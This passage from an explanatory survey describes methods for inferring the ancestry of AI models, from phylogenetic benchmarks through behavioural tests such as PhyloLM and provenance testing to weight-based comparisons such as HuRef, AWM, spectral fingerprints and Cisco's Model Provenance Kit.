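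Bootstrapping, a standard reliability check, did not expose the problem. Researchers rebuild the tree many times from random samples of their data and count how often each group reappears. One incorrect grouping appeared in 52% to 86% of these trees, depending on the method. Bootstrapping measures how consistently the data support a group, so it can't detect an error that runs through all of the data.

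UPGMA got the whole tree right, probably by luck. It assumes equal rates of change, which a statistical test rejected. When Sousa and colleagues simulated evolution along the same tree 100 times, UPGMA found the correct tree in 4% of the simulations, compared with 43% for neighbour joining. One correct result is weak evidence that a method is reliable.

The choice of data mattered as much as the choice of method. The team also recorded where various enzymes cut the viruses' DNA. Neighbour joining made errors when it used the data for all the enzymes, but recovered the true tree when the team left out the data for one enzyme, Sau3AI. Many places in the T7 genome are a single mutation away from the sequence that Sau3AI cuts, so lineages often gained the same cutting site independently.

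Even a correct tree may not reveal what an ancestor was like. Randall, Radford and colleagues (2016), in *An experimental phylogeny to benchmark ancestral sequence reconstruction*, evolved a fluorescent protein along a known tree with 19 final versions and 17 ancestors. All the methods they tested inferred the ancestors' sequences with high accuracy, but even a small error in an inferred sequence could produce a protein that behaved very differently from the real ancestor.

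### Tests on artificial manuscripts

Teemu Roos and Tuomas Heikkilä of the University of Helsinki published a harder test in 2009. Volunteers copied an old Finnish text by hand, producing 67 copies with a known history. Merivuori and Roos report in *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology* that the organisers gave the competing methods only 37 of these copies and deleted parts of some of them. Some copies also had more than one source.

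The scoring considered three manuscripts at a time and checked whether the reconstructed tree agreed with the true one about which of two manuscripts was closer to the third. A perfect tree scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. Scores published by the University of Helsinki cover the Finnish text and two smaller artificial traditions, which according to Hoenen have 21 and 13 manuscripts:

| Method | Finnish text | One smaller tradition | The other smaller tradition |
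|---|---|---|---|
| Roos and colleagues' own compression-based method | 76.0% | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Parsimony | 74.4% | 77.8% | 74.5% |
| Neighbour joining | 64.4% | 81.5% | 76.2% |
| CompLearn, a general compression-based program | 52.7% | 81.5% | 70.6% |

On the Finnish text, even the best method scored only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. No method in the table came first on all three traditions. The competition also included a real medieval tradition whose true tree is unknown, and an expert judged neither of the two submitted trees plausible and useful.

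Merivuori and Roos traced part of CompLearn's failure to missing text. CompLearn tended to group incomplete copies together, even when they came from different branches. Filling the gaps with words chosen at random from the other copies raised its score from 53% to 61%.

The direction of copying was harder to recover than the links between manuscripts. In a separate test of neighbour joining that left out three unusual copies, the University of Helsinki reported a score of 67.9% for the links but only 58.5% for direction, meaning which manuscripts were closer to the original. The lower score is unsurprising because neighbour joining does not infer direction.

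Families of AI models are more like the Finnish copies than the laboratory viruses, because some members have more than one parent, some are missing, and some ancestors survive alongside their descendants. But a model's weights provide billions of numbers to compare, while each Finnish copy was at most about 8,000 characters long.

### Which assumptions hold for AI models

Andrews and Macé identify three assumptions in biologists' software that don't suit manuscripts: each item has one parent, each ancestor has exactly two descendants, and no surviving item descends from another. The table compares these and the other main assumptions with what happens when developers make one model from another.

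| Assumption | Counterpart in AI models | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| All the items share an ancestor | All the models being compared come from one base model | Often not. Models pretrained separately have no common ancestor, but neighbour joining would still connect them. |
| Each item has one parent | Each derivative comes from one earlier model | Yes for fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning, but not for merging. |
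| Each ancestor has exactly two descendants | Each model has two direct derivatives | No. One IBM Granite model has eighteen. |
| No surviving item descends from another | The parent is no longer available | Usually not, because many base models remain public. |
| Changes persist in later copies | Later training leaves earlier changes detectable | Probably after light alteration, but less reliably over a long chain. |
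| The same change rarely happens twice | Unrelated models don't come to look or behave alike | More plausible for weights than for behaviour, because separate developers often use similar training data. |
| Distances add up along the branches | The difference between two models is the sum of the changes that separate them | It depends on the measure. If successive changes to the weights are in unrelated directions, the squares of the ordinary straight-line distances add up, but the distances themselves don't. |
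| All lineages change at the same rate (needed for UPGMA and midpoint rooting) | Each alteration changes a model by a similar amount | No. Quantisation only rounds the weights, while long fine-tuning can change them much more. |
| An outgroup is available to root the tree | There is a relative that branched off before the models being compared | Sometimes, within one family. A separately pretrained model can't serve as an outgroup because it shares no ancestor with the family. |

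## Inferring ancestry from what a model says

An investigator who can only send prompts to a model has to infer its ancestry from its answers. The usual approach is to give several models the same prompts and measure how similar their answers are. Fine-tuning tends to leave much of a model's behaviour unchanged, so a derivative usually answers more like its parent than like an unrelated model. Researchers have used these similarities to draw family trees of many models and to test whether two particular models are related.

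### PhyloLM

Geneticists compare populations by how often different variants of a gene, called alleles, occur in each. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, applied the same calculation to language models. They treat each model as a population, each prompt as a gene and each way of continuing the prompt as an allele. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take 128 fragments of text from mathematical web pages or from solutions to programming exercises. Each fragment breaks off after 20 to 100 characters.
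2. Have every model continue each fragment 32 times, which takes 4,096 requests per model.
3. Keep only the first four characters of each continuation. One model may produce "Biden" as a single token and another as "Bi" and "den", and comparing characters makes these count as the same answer.
4. Calculate the similarity between each pair of models from how often they give the same continuations.
5. Convert the similarities to distances and build a tree by neighbour joining.

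The fragments must allow different continuations. Nearly every model would continue "May the force be with" the same way, so this prompt would reveal nothing about their ancestry.

Let *P*<sub>1</sub>(*a*|*g*) be the share of the first model's continuations of prompt *g* that begin with the characters *a*, and let *P*<sub>2</sub>(*a*|*g*) be the same share for the second model. Their similarity is:

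*S* = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *P*<sub>1</sub>(*a*|*g*) *P*<sub>2</sub>(*a*|*g*) / √[Σ<sub>*g*</sub> Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *P*<sub>1</sub>(*a*|*g*)² × Σ<sub>*g*</sub> Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *P*<sub>2</sub>(*a*|*g*)²]

*S* is 1 if the two models give each continuation as often as each other, and 0 if they never give the same one. The distance between them is −log *S*, which is 0 for identical behaviour and has no upper limit.

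Suppose the only prompt is "The cat sat on the". One model continues with "chai" (the start of "chair") 24 times out of 32 and "sofa" 8 times, while the other produces each 16 times. The numerator is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the denominator is √(0.625 × 0.5), or about 0.56. The similarity is about 0.89 and the distance about 0.11.

Yax and colleagues tested 111 open models and 45 closed ones. They could give the exact fragments to all the open models but only 14 of the closed ones. Chat services add hidden markers to each prompt, so the model no longer continues the same text. The team therefore drew a separate tree for models available only through chat.

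In the main tree, Llama models grouped by version and size, and the Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families also formed clear groups. Falcon, OPT, Pythia and GPT-3 models, which come from four organisations, were mixed together. Yax and colleagues point out that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. If that is why the models were mixed, this part of the tree reflects shared training data rather than shared ancestry.

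The team also tested PhyloLM on a family with a known history, Mistral 7B and eight descendants, but included only the five models that had no descendants of their own in the set. PhyloLM reproduced the true tree with the mathematical fragments, but with the programming fragments it found the right branches and put the root in the wrong place. The team drew its larger trees without roots. Five items can form only 15 unrooted trees, so this was a fairly easy test. It also left out the four ancestors. In the larger trees, Mistral 7B appears at the tip of a branch, like its own descendants. Editors have the same problem when a manuscript's ancestor survives.

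### LLM DNA

PhyloLM uses only the first few characters of each answer. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compared whole answers from 305 models. They gave each model 600 prompts, 100 from each of six standard test sets. A separate embedding model then turned each answer into a list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings got similar lists, even if one used "holiday" and the other "vacation".

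The team joined a model's 600 lists end to end and multiplied the result by a fixed table of random numbers to reduce it to 128 numbers, which they call the model's DNA. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that this kind of random projection approximately preserves distances, so models that gave similar answers have similar DNA.

Wu and colleagues prove that a model and its descendant have similar DNA, a property they call inheritance. But their proof defines evolution as any sufficiently small change in behaviour, so it would apply equally to two models with separate origins that happened to behave alike. The proof therefore shows that this DNA reflects behaviour, but not that it reflects descent.

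To measure accuracy, the team took 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs that they assumed were unrelated. They trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The classifier was right 92% to 93% of the time, depending on the embedding model, compared with 74% for one based on PhyloLM's distances. Replacing the prompts with strings of random words made little difference.

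Random pairs are an easy test because the two models in most pairs probably come from different families. When the team used only models with the same Qwen tokenizer, accuracy fell to between 83% and 87%. The published scores imply that about 70% of the pairs in that test were related, so always answering "related" would have been about 70% accurate.

Wu and colleagues examined the pairs that the classifier labelled as related but that had no recorded relationship, and concluded that many were in fact related. Some of their examples are different generations of Qwen, which may well be related. Others are less convincing, such as a small coding model built on Qwen3 paired with Meta's Llama 3 and with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Qwen's developer, Meta and OpenAI pretrained their models separately, so similar training data is a likelier explanation than descent.

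The method is more useful when other evidence has already narrowed the possibilities. The model cards for Vicuna-7B v1.1 and Orca-2-13B list Llama as the parent but don't specify which Llama model. Vicuna's DNA fell among the base versions of Llama and Orca's among the chat versions, which suggests that Vicuna came from a base version and Orca from a chat version.

The team then built a tree by neighbour joining and rooted it at its midpoint. Older models such as Google's Flan-T5 were generally nearer the root and newer ones nearer the tips. Wu and colleagues interpret long branches as fast evolution and conclude that Qwen and Gemma evolved faster than Llama. But midpoint rooting assumes equal rates of evolution, which contradicts that conclusion. The tree also connects families that have no common ancestor, so its root doesn't represent any real model.

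Branch lengths are also a poor guide to how much training separates two models. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 10 mathematical examples moved its DNA a distance of 0.69, and fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples moved it only slightly further, to 0.80. Some of the first 0.69 may be random variation, because the models' answers differ from one run to the next.

### Testing a suspected parent

A tree places every model somewhere among the others, even one with no relatives in the data. To check whether a particular link exists, an investigator needs a test that can come back negative. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents such a test, which requires only black-box access.

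The researchers give the same random prompts to the model under investigation, its suspected parent and a group of control models that are not its ancestors. They then compare the model's answers with those of the suspected parent and each control, looking only at the first token. If the model and its suspected parent agree on 500 of 1,000 prompts, their similarity is 50%.

For each control, the null hypothesis is that the model is no more similar to its suspected parent than to that control. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. The test reports a link only if it rejects the null hypothesis for every control. The Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting even one null hypothesis at or below 5%.

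Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. In the main experiments, the test picked the most similar base model, with no suspected parent named in advance, and checked whether it was significantly closer than all the others. In the table, precision is the share of reported links that were real, and recall is the share of real links that the test found.

| Prompts per model | Precision, models with 1–4 billion weights | Recall, same models | Precision, models with under 1 billion weights | Recall, same models |
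|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95% and recall was 80% to 90%. Precision rose to nearly 100% when the team named the suspected parent in advance.

Using more prompts uncovered more real links but also produced more false ones. Suppose a model agrees with its suspected parent on 50% of prompts and with the closest control on 48%. That difference could easily be due to chance with 1,000 prompts (p ≈ 0.19) but would be highly significant with 10,000 (p ≈ 0.002). However, a real two-point difference could come from similar training data rather than ancestry, and adding prompts can't rule that out.

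The 5% limit therefore covers only errors from the random choice of prompts, not errors from assuming that unusual similarity means descent. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they can check this assumption only by experiment. In their data, the true parent was the most similar base model in 93% of cases for the larger models and 89% for the smaller ones.

### What the control group contributes

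No fixed level of similarity proves descent, because even unrelated models often produce the same next word. The controls show how much agreement to expect between unrelated models.

Controls that are too different from the suspected parent set this baseline too low. The clinic's chatbot might resemble any medical model because both use medical language. If all the controls were general-purpose models, that resemblance could look like descent, so the controls should include unrelated medical models. A control that is derived from the suspected parent, or was trained on very similar data, sets the baseline too high and can hide a real link.

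Nikolić and colleagues measured the effect of a poor control group by using only four randomly chosen controls, instead of the full 10 for the larger models and 57 for the smaller ones. Precision fell to 55% for the larger models, which were all general-purpose, and to below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models.

Good controls must be unrelated to the suspected parent, so an investigator needs to know some of the ancestry that the test is meant to infer. Most repositories don't list a parent. Base models with well-documented origins are the safest choice, though few may exist in a specialised field.

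### Searching a pool of candidates

An investigator may have dozens of possible parents, and testing each one separately produces many false matches. If each test had an independent 5% chance of a false match, testing 50 unrelated models would produce at least one 92% of the time. A model may also have several ancestors among the candidates, such as a parent and a grandparent.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test all the candidates together. Their null hypothesis is that every candidate is equally distant from the model under investigation. They measure how far the closest candidate's distance falls below the average, then repeatedly shuffle the distances among the candidates within each prompt to see how often chance produces a gap at least as large. If that happens at most 5% of the time, they move the closest candidate into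 a set of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest. They stop when no remaining candidate is significantly closer than the others.

The team proved that, with enough prompts, the final set contains all the true ancestors at least 95% of the time. They tested the method on 455 models with up to three billion weights each, using 100,000 prompts. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 members.

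The 95% guarantee depends on ancestors being closer to the model than unrelated models are, but its stated conditions concern only the statistics of the prompts and distances. If heavy fine-tuning has left a model no more similar to its parent than to the other candidates, the null hypothesis is true, so the procedure should stop immediately about 95% of the time and miss the parent. A separate theorem, that the method will probably find exactly the right set, explicitly assumes that every ancestor is closer than every other candidate.

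The guarantee also doesn't limit how many unrelated models enter the set. Qiu and colleagues found that when a model had at most one ancestor among the candidates, results got worse as the pool grew. They attribute this to candidates that resemble the true ancestor, such as other models from its family.

They also propose using the first p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score" in disputes over copying. It averaged more than 0.85 when the pool contained no ancestors and was close to zero when the pool contained any. However, a high p-value means only that the test found no unusually close candidate. This could also happen if the test used too few prompts or the pool left out the real parent.

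### What behaviour alone cannot distinguish

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. When that happens, no similarity threshold can separate derived models from independent ones.

Similarity also doesn't show which model descends from the other. If two models agree on 60% of prompts, that figure is the same whichever came first. And if the true parent isn't among the candidates, a test could wrongly identify another model derived from it as the parent.

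Kuditipudi and colleagues look for traces of a particular training run rather than general resemblance. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model tends to retain examples from late in training better than earlier ones. A model derived from that run should therefore assign slightly higher probabilities to the later examples. A model trained separately on the same data in a different order should not show this pattern.

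The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the original training run. Because the order of the data was random, the test gives exact p-values whatever the data contained. The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. In the three weakest Pythia results, fine-tuning had also made the models much worse at predicting the original training data.

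The test also exposed an apparent error in the public documentation of a widely used Pythia model. According to the documentation, the developers removed duplicates from the model's training data, but the order of the data it memorized matched the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10<sup>−60</sup>.

The main obstacle is that the investigator needs at least part of the original training data, in the order it was used, and developers may be unwilling to disclose this. The test works best with grey-box access, although Kuditipudi and colleagues could also estimate the probabilities from a model's answers. A positive result would not by itself prove that weights were copied, because a student trained on a model's outputs is not independent of that model's training run. Zhu and colleagues test directly for shared starting weights, but they need the weights of both models.

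### When a conversation changes the fingerprint

All these methods assume that a model's characteristic behaviour stays the same across conversations. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) shows that this behaviour can change when a model continues a conversation that another model began.

The study concerns companies that resell access to other companies' models. A dishonest reseller could start a conversation with the model the customer paid for and then switch to a cheaper one. Switching after the fourth turn of an eight-turn conversation would save 52% to 61% of the cost. Tian trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a text and measured how often it detected the substitute. The false-positive rate was between 6% and 10%.

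| Model the customer paid for | Substitute | Detected in the substitute's own conversation | Detected after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |

The size of the effect depended strongly on which model began the conversation. A weaker classifier, based on short sequences of words and characters, also lost much of its accuracy when Sol went first.

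The effect came from the substitute imitating the style of the earlier replies. Much of it disappeared when Tian had another model paraphrase those replies. When they were instead rewritten in the style of a third model, the substitute's answers became more like that third model's. Direct copying played little part, since only 1.3% of the sequences of eight word pieces in DeepSeek's answers appeared earlier in the conversation. The effect was still present six turns after the switch. Training the classifier on conversations with a switch helped it detect substitutes it had seen in training, but not a new one.

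Long conversations can also make an honest service look dishonest. Some tests prompt a model for random numbers and compare its answers with those it gives in new conversations. When prompted for a random digit, Google's Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of new conversations, but after a long conversation it answered 7 77% of the time. After long conversations, a test calibrated on new ones rejected the genuine Gemma model every time and the genuine Sonnet model 28% of the time.

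Tian's proposed correction, called LINEUP, gives the official model the same conversation history as the service under test. The investigator collects four official replies for each turn, and a classifier ranks all five replies by how closely they resemble the official model's writing. If the service is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places, so it will come last a fifth of the time. One last place is therefore weak evidence, and the test combines the ranks from several turns. After four turns it detected 81% of substitutions and wrongly rejected 5.6% of honest conversations. The 16 official replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

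The official replies have to be collected at about the same time as the service's. In an earlier run, when the two were collected two to four days apart, LINEUP rejected 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet conversations. A reseller that knew how the classifier scored replies could also generate eight replies and send the one that looked most genuine. In tests on open models, this reduced the detection rate from 90% to 78%.

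Tian tested whether a service was running a particular model, not whether its model descended from another. But anyone inferring ancestry from chat transcripts could make the same mistake and attribute a style to ancestry when it came from earlier messages. Giving the suspected parent and all the controls the same message history should reduce that risk. LINEUP can't establish ancestry, because a fine-tuned derivative of the official model could fail the test just as an unrelated model would.

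## Testing from the weights whether two models are related

Models trained separately on similar data can behave alike, but their weights are usually very different. An investigator with access to both models' weights can therefore often determine whether the models are related when tests of behaviour cannot.

### Why distance between weights is informative

The simplest comparison lists each model's weights in the same order and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, *a* and *b*:

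cos(*a*,*b*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*b*<sub>*i*</sub> / √[Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>² × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *b*<sub>*i*</sub>²]

The similarity is 100% if the lists are identical or differ only in scale, and close to zero if they are unrelated. Two lists of *n* random numbers centred on zero typically have a similarity of about ±1/√*n*, which is about ±0.001% for seven billion weights.

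Pretraining starts from random weights, and a vast number of different settings work equally well, so there is no reason to expect two separate runs to end with similar weights. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work and only adjusts them. *HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared the original Llama 7B with ten of its derivatives and with four models of the same size trained from scratch. The derivatives' similarity to the original ranged from 99.58% to 99.98%, with the lowest score for a model that had an enlarged vocabulary and further pretraining on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text. The separately trained models scored between 0.95% and 1.51%. Those scores are still roughly a thousand times higher than random numbers would produce, so some weights presumably take similar values in any model of this design.

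Weights change most early in pretraining. The team pretrained a model with 350 million weights and saved a copy every 50,000 steps. The similarity between successive copies rose from 56% near the start to 94% near the end. Fine-tuning comes after the weights have settled and usually involves far less data than pretraining.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 7B while penalising similarity to its original weights. When the similarity had fallen to 97%, the model's average score on eight standard tests had dropped from 63% to 40%. A gentler method might do less damage, but the result suggests that a developer can't easily train away a model's similarity to its parent without harming its abilities.

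### Traces of the random start

Even full pretraining does not erase a model's starting weights. A number called the seed determines the random values a model starts with. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported traces of these initial values in the released weights of large models. To find out which chips Chinese developers had used, the investigators generated the initial values that different seeds and hardware layouts would produce, then searched for them in the released weights.

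The search covered about six trillion combinations, so some would match by chance, and the investigators expected the best of these matches to reach about 8 standard deviations. The best matches for the six models at the centre of the report ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. The method's results also agreed with the developers' statements about hardware for all 24 models for which such statements existed.

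Such traces can last because training adds a change to each initial value without necessarily erasing it. The trace in any single weight may be tiny, but a model has billions of weights. If the initial and final values of 100 million weights have a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 100 standard deviations above the zero expected by chance. *SeedPrints* (Tong and colleagues) found that models with Llama-style and Qwen-style designs keep an identifiable mark of their random seed through pretraining and later adaptation.

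These traces can also provide clues about lineage. Kimi K3.1-Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, has the same seed as the earlier Kimi K3, and Unemployment Labs suggests that it may be K3 with further training. But a shared seed doesn't prove that one model came from the other, because a developer can use the same seed for two separate training runs. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, has mostly older weights but contains a small part that matches newer chips.

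### Comparing quantities that rearrangement leaves fixed

Cosine similarity works only if the two models' corresponding weights are listed in the same order. For example, a tiny network that computes 3*f*(2*x*) + *f*(−*x*), where *f* is some fixed function, has two hidden units, the intermediate parts that each apply *f* once. Its weights, listed layer by layer, are 2, −1, 3 and 1. If somebody swaps the two units, the list becomes −1, 2, 1 and 3. The network's output stays the same, but the cosine similarity between the two lists is only 2/15, or about 13%. Real models have thousands of hidden units in each layer, so reordering them can make a copy look unrelated to its original.

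Rescaling causes the same problem. In many designs, a model multiplies two tables of weights together, so doubling one and halving the other changes every number in both without affecting the result. Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin could make such changes.

HuRef avoids this problem by comparing products in which the changes cancel out. One is *XW*<sub>Q</sub>*W*<sub>K</sub><sup>T</sup>*X*<sup>T</sup>, where *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>K</sub> are tables that an attention head uses to decide which tokens are relevant to one another, and *X* holds the embeddings, or lists of numbers, that represent 4,096 tokens. Two similar products cover the rest of the attention head and the feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues chose rare tokens because later training changes their embeddings least. They calculated the products for the last two layers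 of each model and compared them by cosine similarity.

Thirteen derivatives of Llama 7B scored between 83% and almost 100%. Four small models trained for the study on the same data with different seeds scored 2.1% to 2.4% against one another, so shared training data did not produce a false match. Most comparisons among 24 separately pretrained models scored near zero, but two sizes of Meta's OPT scored 46%. Models in one series can evidently resemble each other on this measure even when neither is a fine-tuned version of the other.

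HuRef is less reliable after very long further training. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, developed a method to handle this case. It has four steps:

1. Find the tokens that both models' vocabularies contain, and compare the columns of the two embedding tables.
2. Pair each column in one model with a column in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. This reverses any reordering or change of sign.
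3. Apply the same pairing to the *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>K</sub> tables in every layer, then compare them with centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that rotation and rescaling don't affect.
4. Average the scores across layers. If the models have different numbers of layers, pair the most similar layers first.

The calculation takes less than 30 seconds on an ordinary graphics card. The team tested it on 60 pairs of a base model and its derivative, and 90 pairs of unrelated models. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 1.5%. Most derivatives scored far higher, including a Qwen coding model that had been trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens.

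AWM separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly, but sometimes by a small margin. The lowest-scoring related pair was an eight-billion-weight Llama model and a one-billion-weight model pruned from it. The published statistics imply that this pair scored only about 4%. A more heavily pruned model could plausibly score as low as an unrelated one.

### Tests that give p-values

HuRef and AWM produce similarity scores, so the investigator has to choose a threshold. Zhu and colleagues instead calculate how likely a match would be if two models had started from independent random weights.

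The test relies on the arbitrary order of a model's hidden units. The random starting weights are equally likely in any order, and standard training methods treat all units alike, so training was just as likely to produce a shuffled version of the model as the actual one. If the model is independent of a suspected relative, its actual order should match the relative's no better than a shuffled order would. If the actual order gives a closer match than each of 99 shuffled versions, the p-value is 1/100.

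The shuffled versions serve the same purpose as the control models in Nikolić and colleagues' black-box test, but the investigator doesn't need to know the ancestry of any other model. Similar training data can't produce a false link, because the p-value is valid whatever data the models learned from.

Getting very small p-values this way would take an impractical number of shuffles. A faster version pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other. In a derivative, units tend to pair with the unit in the same position, while in an independent model the pairing is random. A standard rank correlation test converts each layer's pairing into a p-value, and another formula combines these p-values.

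Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, which formed 210 pairs, 69 of them related. Every related pair had a negligible p-value, even when one model was Llemma, which had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2. Comparing outputs was less reliable, because Code Llama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than two independent models' predictions differed from each other. In a separate comparison, the test linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

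A small p-value is strong evidence that two models share starting weights, but it has a narrow meaning:

- It is not the probability that the models are unrelated.
- It does not measure how much one model inherited from the other. A lightly fine-tuned model and one that has trained on hundreds of billions of further tokens can both have p-values too small for the software to represent.
- It does not distinguish a parent from a sibling, a problem for anyone trying to assemble a whole family tree.

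A large p-value doesn't prove independence, because reordering a derivative's hidden units hides the link from the test. The team designed a more robust version for feed-forward layers that contain two parallel tables of weights. It pairs up the two models' hidden units twice, once using each table's outputs, and checks whether the pairings agree. Reordering affects both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't hide the link. This version also works on models with different architectures. When the team replaced individual feed-forward layers of a Llama 2 derivative with newly trained ones, the test still found the link.

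The robust version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for 141 independent pairs were spread about as evenly between 0 and 1 as true p-values would be. An investigator should still use a strict threshold. When the team compared two OLMo models that they had trained from different random starts, one of the four results was 0.027, low enough to count as a link at a 5% threshold. The real links in these experiments produced values below 10<sup>−60</sup>, so a much stricter threshold would have missed none of them.

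The label "distilled" can be misleading. The robust version of the test linked DistilGPT-2, a distilled version of GPT-2, to the original with a value of about 10<sup>−63</sup>, which implies that DistilGPT-2 also inherited weights from GPT-2.

### The spectral method

Chen and colleagues wanted a method that could also recognise models from the same series, even when they have different sizes and share no weights. Their method uses the singular values of a table of weights *W*. The table turns one list of numbers into another, stretching it in some directions and shrinking it in others, and the singular values σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub> and so on are the stretching factors. They stay the same when the rows or columns of the table are reordered or rotated.

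The method reduces each table to one number:

*t*(*W*) = √(σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>² + …)

*t* equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so software can calculate it without finding the singular values. A table with singular values of 3 and 4 has *t* = 5, as does one with singular values of 5 and 0, so *t* alone doesn't distinguish them.

A model has seven types of table in each layer, four for attention and three for the feed-forward part. For each type *c*, the trace fingerprint τ<sub>*c*</sub> is the list of *t* values from the first layer to the last. If one model has fewer layers, the method stretches its list to the same length by interpolation. The similarity of models A and B is the average correlation across the seven types:

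*S*(A,B) = average over *c* of Corr(τ<sub>*c*</sub>(A), τ<sub>*c*</sub>(B))

Suppose one type of table has values of 10, 12 and 15 across the layers of a three-layer model. A second model with values of 20, 24 and 30 has a correlation of 1 with the first, because its values rise in the same pattern. A third model with values of 15, 12 and 10 has a correlation of about −0.97 with the first. The score compares how the size of the weights changes with depth, not the weights themselves.

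Chen and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of relationship:

| Relationship | Pairs | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent origin: different developers or training processes | 27 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Same series: different sizes of one product | 10 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Shared base: a base model and its derivative | 20 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

The clear gap below 0.997 makes derivatives easy to recognise with the spectral method, but AWM separates them from same-series pairs equally well. The spectral method is better at distinguishing same-series pairs from independent ones. It scored the same-series pair higher 85% of the time, compared with 26% for AWM. AWM does badly here because it tests for inherited weights, and models in a series often have none. The spectral method's ranges for the two groups still overlap, so a score of 0.55 could belong to either. Four comparisons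 between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models averaged 0.48.

The table lists all 57 real pairs in the study. The study's total of more than 110 also counts a second copy of each pair, with a little random noise added to the weights. The noise was meant to leave the models working normally. Chen and colleagues describe the scores as stable, and most were, but the score for two sizes of Google's Gemma fell from 0.62 to 0.03, and the score for Mistral 7B and Mixtral fell from 0.87 to 0.43. For the real pairs alone, the published scores imply that the method ranked same-series pairs above independent ones about 96% of the time, so the noisy copies evidently lowered the overall result.

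One of the same-series pairs, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, may also be a case of descent. Zeng, Chen and colleagues treat Mixtral as derived from Mistral 7B by upcycling, which turns a model into a larger one with several specialised parts. In Chen and colleagues' data, AWM gave this pair a score of 67%, while no other same-series pair scored above 9%.

Derivatives all score close to 1, so the trace fingerprint can't show how much a developer altered them. To measure that, Chen and colleagues compare the main directions in which each table stretches its input, concentrating on the directions and layers that differ most. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on increasing amounts of data, its alignment with the original fell steadily from 0.976 after 5,200 examples to 0.889 after 52,000. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean long training, because storing a Qwen model's weights in 4 bits reduced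 its alignment to 0.357.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues) combines the spectral approach with HuRef's protection against rearrangement by calculating the singular values of products of attention tables. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the singular values of one type of feed-forward table and reports stable results after quantisation, pruning and changes related to distillation.

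Chen and colleagues gave a score of 0.999 to a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, but they compared it with the Qwen model it started from. The score therefore confirms where the distilled model's weights came from and gives no information about its teacher, R1.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit combines several kinds of evidence in free software. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, it begins by comparing the two models' configurations and labels them related if their architecture specifications are identical. If this check is inconclusive, it examines five signals in the weights:

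- the geometric relationships between token embeddings
- the sizes of the embeddings, which reflect how often words appeared in the training data
- the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning hardly changes
- the way the overall size of the weights varies with depth, much as in the trace fingerprint
- the direct cosine similarity of a sample of weights from corresponding layers

The kit combines these into a score from 0 to 1. If it can't calculate one of them, for instance when the models have different numbers of layers, it uses the others. It also compares tokenizers but leaves this comparison out of the score, because unrelated models such as StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer.

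Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, using a threshold of 0.70. The kit classified 96.4% of the 111 pairs correctly, with a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%. These figures imply that it missed three links and reported one false link. It found every ordinary derivative, such as fine-tuned and quantised models, and correctly rejected unrelated models that shared a tokenizer.

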